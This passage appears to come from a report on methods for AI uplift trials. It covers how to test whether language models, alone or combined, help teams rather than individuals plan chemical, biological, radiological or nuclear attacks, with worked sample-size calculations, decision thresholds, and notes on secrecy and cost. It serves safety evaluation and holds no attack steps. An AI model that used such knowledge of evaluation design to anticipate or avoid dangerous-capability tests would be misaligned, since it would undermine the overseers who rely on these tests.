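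STREAM's criteria cover benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. Some of that guidance would have to change for teams. For example, they warn that participants who know each other may help each other and so distort measures of individual performance. In a team trial, help within a team is part of what evaluators want to measure, and only help between teams is a problem. They also note that people with several models can check one model's answers against another's, which may not suit a developer that wants to assess a single model.

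For teams, the standard would need to add the number of teams, their size, whether members already knew one another, who did what, and who had access to AI. It should also require the spread of scores between teams, because an average can hide one exceptional team. For combined systems, it would need to require the version and safeguards of every model and tool, with results for each one alone and for the combination. It should also require the test date, since any supplier could change its product and make the result obsolete.

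### Comparing individuals and teams

A full comparison has six arms. Individuals and teams each work with no AI, one model, or several models and tools. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No AI | One model | Several models and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 40 | 50 | 54 |
| Teams of three | 50 | 66 | 76 |

Each question about groups has its own comparison.

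| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much does one model help individuals? | 50 − 40 | 10 |
| How much does one model help teams? | 66 − 50 | 16 |
| How much more does it help teams than individuals? | 16 − 10 | 6 |
| How much do further models and tools add for teams? | 76 − 66 | 10 |
| How much do they add for individuals? | 54 − 50 | 4 |
| How much of a team's total gain would a test of one person with one model miss? | (76 − 50) − 10 | 16 |

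The third row is the interaction between teamwork and AI. If it is zero, the usual test of individuals gives the right uplift for teams. If it is negative, that test overstates the uplift, perhaps because team members already supply what the model offers.

The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale, because teams may gain more percentage points while individuals gain more in relative terms. Evaluators should choose the scale in advance. Percentage points are more useful for estimating expected harm.

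A team of three has three times the labour of one person. To separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra labour, evaluators can, without recruiting more participants, draw random sets of three from the people who worked alone and count a set as successful if any member finished the task. If 6% of individuals finish, about 17% of such sets would succeed, assuming independent results. Real teams that finish 12% of the time would then be doing worse than three people working separately.

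The arm with several models and tools changes two things at once, so if it scores higher, evaluators won't know whether the extra models or the tools were responsible. Another arm with one model and the tools would answer this but add to the cost, so it makes sense to compare the combinations automatically first and give people only the most capable ones.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends assigning participants to trial arms in units that match how they influence one another. For a coordinated group, that means assigning whole teams. If only some members had AI, its advice would still reach the others. Each team also counts as one observation in the analysis, because its members share their successes and mistakes.

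Keeping AI out of the comparison arms is harder than it used to be. Search engines now include AI-written answers, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours, especially if a bonus depends on the result. If one member of a team does this, the whole team gains access to AI. Monitored devices help, but researchers cannot supervise participants at home during a trial that runs for weeks.

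### How many teams a trial needs

Suppose 6% of teams finish a task without AI, close to the rate for individuals in the largest laboratory trial, and AI raises this to 12%. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of teams needed in each arm is then:

7.85 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353

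The figure 7.85 follows from the 80% and 5% targets. Two arms of three-person teams would need about 2,100 people, almost 14 times the number in that laboratory trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter false-alarm level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the requirement to about 600 teams per arm, or 3,600 people in total.

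Even this would show only whether AI helps teams. Measuring the interaction takes four arms (individuals and teams, each with and without AI), and the uncertainty in all four adds up. If completion rates were similar to those above, detecting an interaction of six percentage points would take about 706 individuals or teams in each arm, or about 5,600 people in total. Detecting an interaction half that size would take four times as many.

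This is why evaluators tend to use measures that give more information per team. With a graded score, detecting a rise of half a standard deviation takes about 63 teams per arm, or 378 people in two arms. (A standard deviation measures how far scores typically spread around the average.) Detecting an interaction of that size takes about 1,000 people. But a higher score may not bring a team closer to finishing. Reports from Anthropic's recent expert teams scored poorly on feasibility even when their overall scores were relatively high.

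Staged tasks also need fewer participants, because a team that fails one stage can receive a correct intermediate result and attempt the next. Every team then provides evidence about the later stages. But evaluators can't see how an early mistake affects later work (one such mistake spoiled a RAND team's plan), and they lose evidence about how well members pass work to one another. They could compromise by letting some teams carry their own results forward.

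Specialists can score plans that nobody carries out, but they may overrate a well-written plan or miss a practical problem that would appear in the first hour of laboratory work. Evaluators can measure how much specialists disagree, though specialists who agree can still be wrong. For a harmless task such as the detergent project, a second laboratory could carry out a sample of the plans to check the specialists' scores.

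After their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, and that evaluators should instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. They added that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed observation would help with teams, since a score cannot show whether a colleague caught a model's mistake. But developers' capability thresholds require a yes-or-no decision, and description alone leaves developers free to decide as they like after seeing the results.

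### Turning results into a decision

In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and outside specialists published a rule for making this decision in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They divided participants into three groups. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another planned only without the model, and the last planned only with it. This design measures how much the model helps people write new plans and improve existing ones.

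Specialists scored the plans on measures including accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which plans had AI help. The model counts as giving material uplift if, on at least one measure, the gain is statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures and is at least 10% of the measure's scale. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised plans. An overall finding of uplift also requires the results to pass separate tests of the quality and reliability of the model's instructions.

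The study tested a model before release with 527 non-experts across the four CBRN fields. It found material uplift only in the radiological field. Amazon then trained the model to reduce this uplift and updated its filters, and the results of a repeat test no longer exceeded the thresholds. Few other uplift trials have had a rule that led so clearly to a decision and a follow-up.

The paper calls its participants "red teams", but they appear to have been individuals who wrote their own plans. In the biology study, each played a lone actor with $7,500. The framework's statistics would work equally well if every plan came from a team. Replacing each of the biology study's 139 participants with a team of three would require 417 people.

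Other parts of the framework would need more work. It excludes anyone with a completed degree in the relevant field, on the grounds that they could already plan an attack without a model. If this rule applied to every member, it would exclude a team of one expert and two novices, which may be the kind of team that gains most from a model. Evaluators would instead need to limit the team's combined skills.

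The design also gives no group a second day without the model. People may improve their plans because they have four more hours, and a team may improve further because its members have learned to work together. Some teams should return on the second day without AI so that evaluators can subtract this improvement.

The 10% rule works poorly when success is rare. Technical specialists gave the model-assisted biology plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon. A model that raised a team's chance from 3% to 12% would quadruple the risk but still fall short of the required ten-point gain. In a small sample, a real gain may also fail to reach statistical significance. Correcting for ten measures would raise the number of teams needed per arm in the graded-score example from 63 to about 107. A trial that misses the threshold should report the largest gain that its data cannot rule out.

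The rule tests whether a model helps a given kind of participant, not whether it helps teams more than individuals. Evaluators could apply it to teams and individuals separately and also report the interaction, which is the difference between the model's effects on the two. If teams exceed the threshold but individuals do not, the developer has a reason to strengthen safeguards, even when the interaction is too uncertain to be statistically significant.

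### Who should run the tests

A developer can test its unreleased model in combination with open-weight models and, if their terms allow it, rivals' released products, but normally not with rivals' unreleased models. The developer also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and it chooses the task, the participants and the threshold.

Government AI safety and security institutes may have wider access because several companies can give them models before release. McCaslin and colleagues already suggest giving them details too sensitive to publish. An institute could also use intelligence about real groups to choose realistic profiles. But an institute with separate access to two models may still lack permission to use them together, and two companies' models may not be ready at the same time. Where access is voluntary, a company could also refuse the test it expects to do worst on.

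Developers could reasonably test individuals using one model, since they need those tests for every release, while an institute or independent evaluator tests teams and combined systems once or twice a year. Some releases would fall between these less frequent tests. Using shared tasks would make the results easier to compare. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in uplift trials, lists standard task libraries and versioned testing infrastructure among the emerging solutions.

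Zhang proposes that an outside body check whether each company describes attackers on all six attributes and whether its tests match those descriptions. The descriptions would also be entered in a public register, kept by the same body, before the results are known. This would stop a company from deciding after a worrying result that it had tested the wrong kind of group.

#### Secrecy and participant safety

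A finding that certain models and tools work especially well together could guide attackers and embarrass several companies. Evaluators can publish the design, the number of teams, the decision rule and the outcome without naming the combination. Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for withholding sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party that confirms receiving them in the published report. Evaluators can be much more open about tests that use harmless tasks, but those tests are less closely related to the threat.

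They are also safer for participants. McCaslin and colleagues recommend review by an ethics board and advice from outside experts, particularly for laboratory work, where people can be injured. An exercise in which strangers plan an attack together also gives them practice and introduces them to possible accomplices. The detergent project avoids this. Evaluators still need to protect participants' identities and keep teams apart in the laboratory so that one team's contamination doesn't ruin another's work.

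#### Cost and the case for spending on safeguards

Paying 2,118 people $30 an hour for 156 hours of sessions, as many as in the largest laboratory trial, would cost about $9.9 million, excluding laboratory and staff costs. At the same rate, pay for a ten-hour planning exercise with 378 people would cost about $113,000. The planning exercise would give much weaker evidence about laboratory work, but most developers could afford it.

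Critics could reasonably argue that the money would do more good spent on safeguards. A trial prevents nothing by itself, and it wastes money if the company would apply the same safeguards whatever the result. Its value depends on whether the result could change an expensive decision.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model greatly helps small groups. An extra safeguard would prevent $40 million of expected harm if the model does help them that much, and none otherwise. If the safeguard costs $5 million, buying it without a test has an expected net benefit of $3 million. A perfectly accurate test would let the developer buy it only when needed, raising the expected net benefit to $7 million before the cost of the test. The test is therefore worth up to $4 million. If the safeguard costs only $500,000, the test is worth at most $400,000. A real trial would be worth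 less in both cases because its result could be wrong.

Developers should therefore adopt safeguards that impose little burden without waiting for a team trial. Trials make more sense before developers adopt burdensome measures, including those that block legitimate research, and before the irreversible release of an open-weight model.
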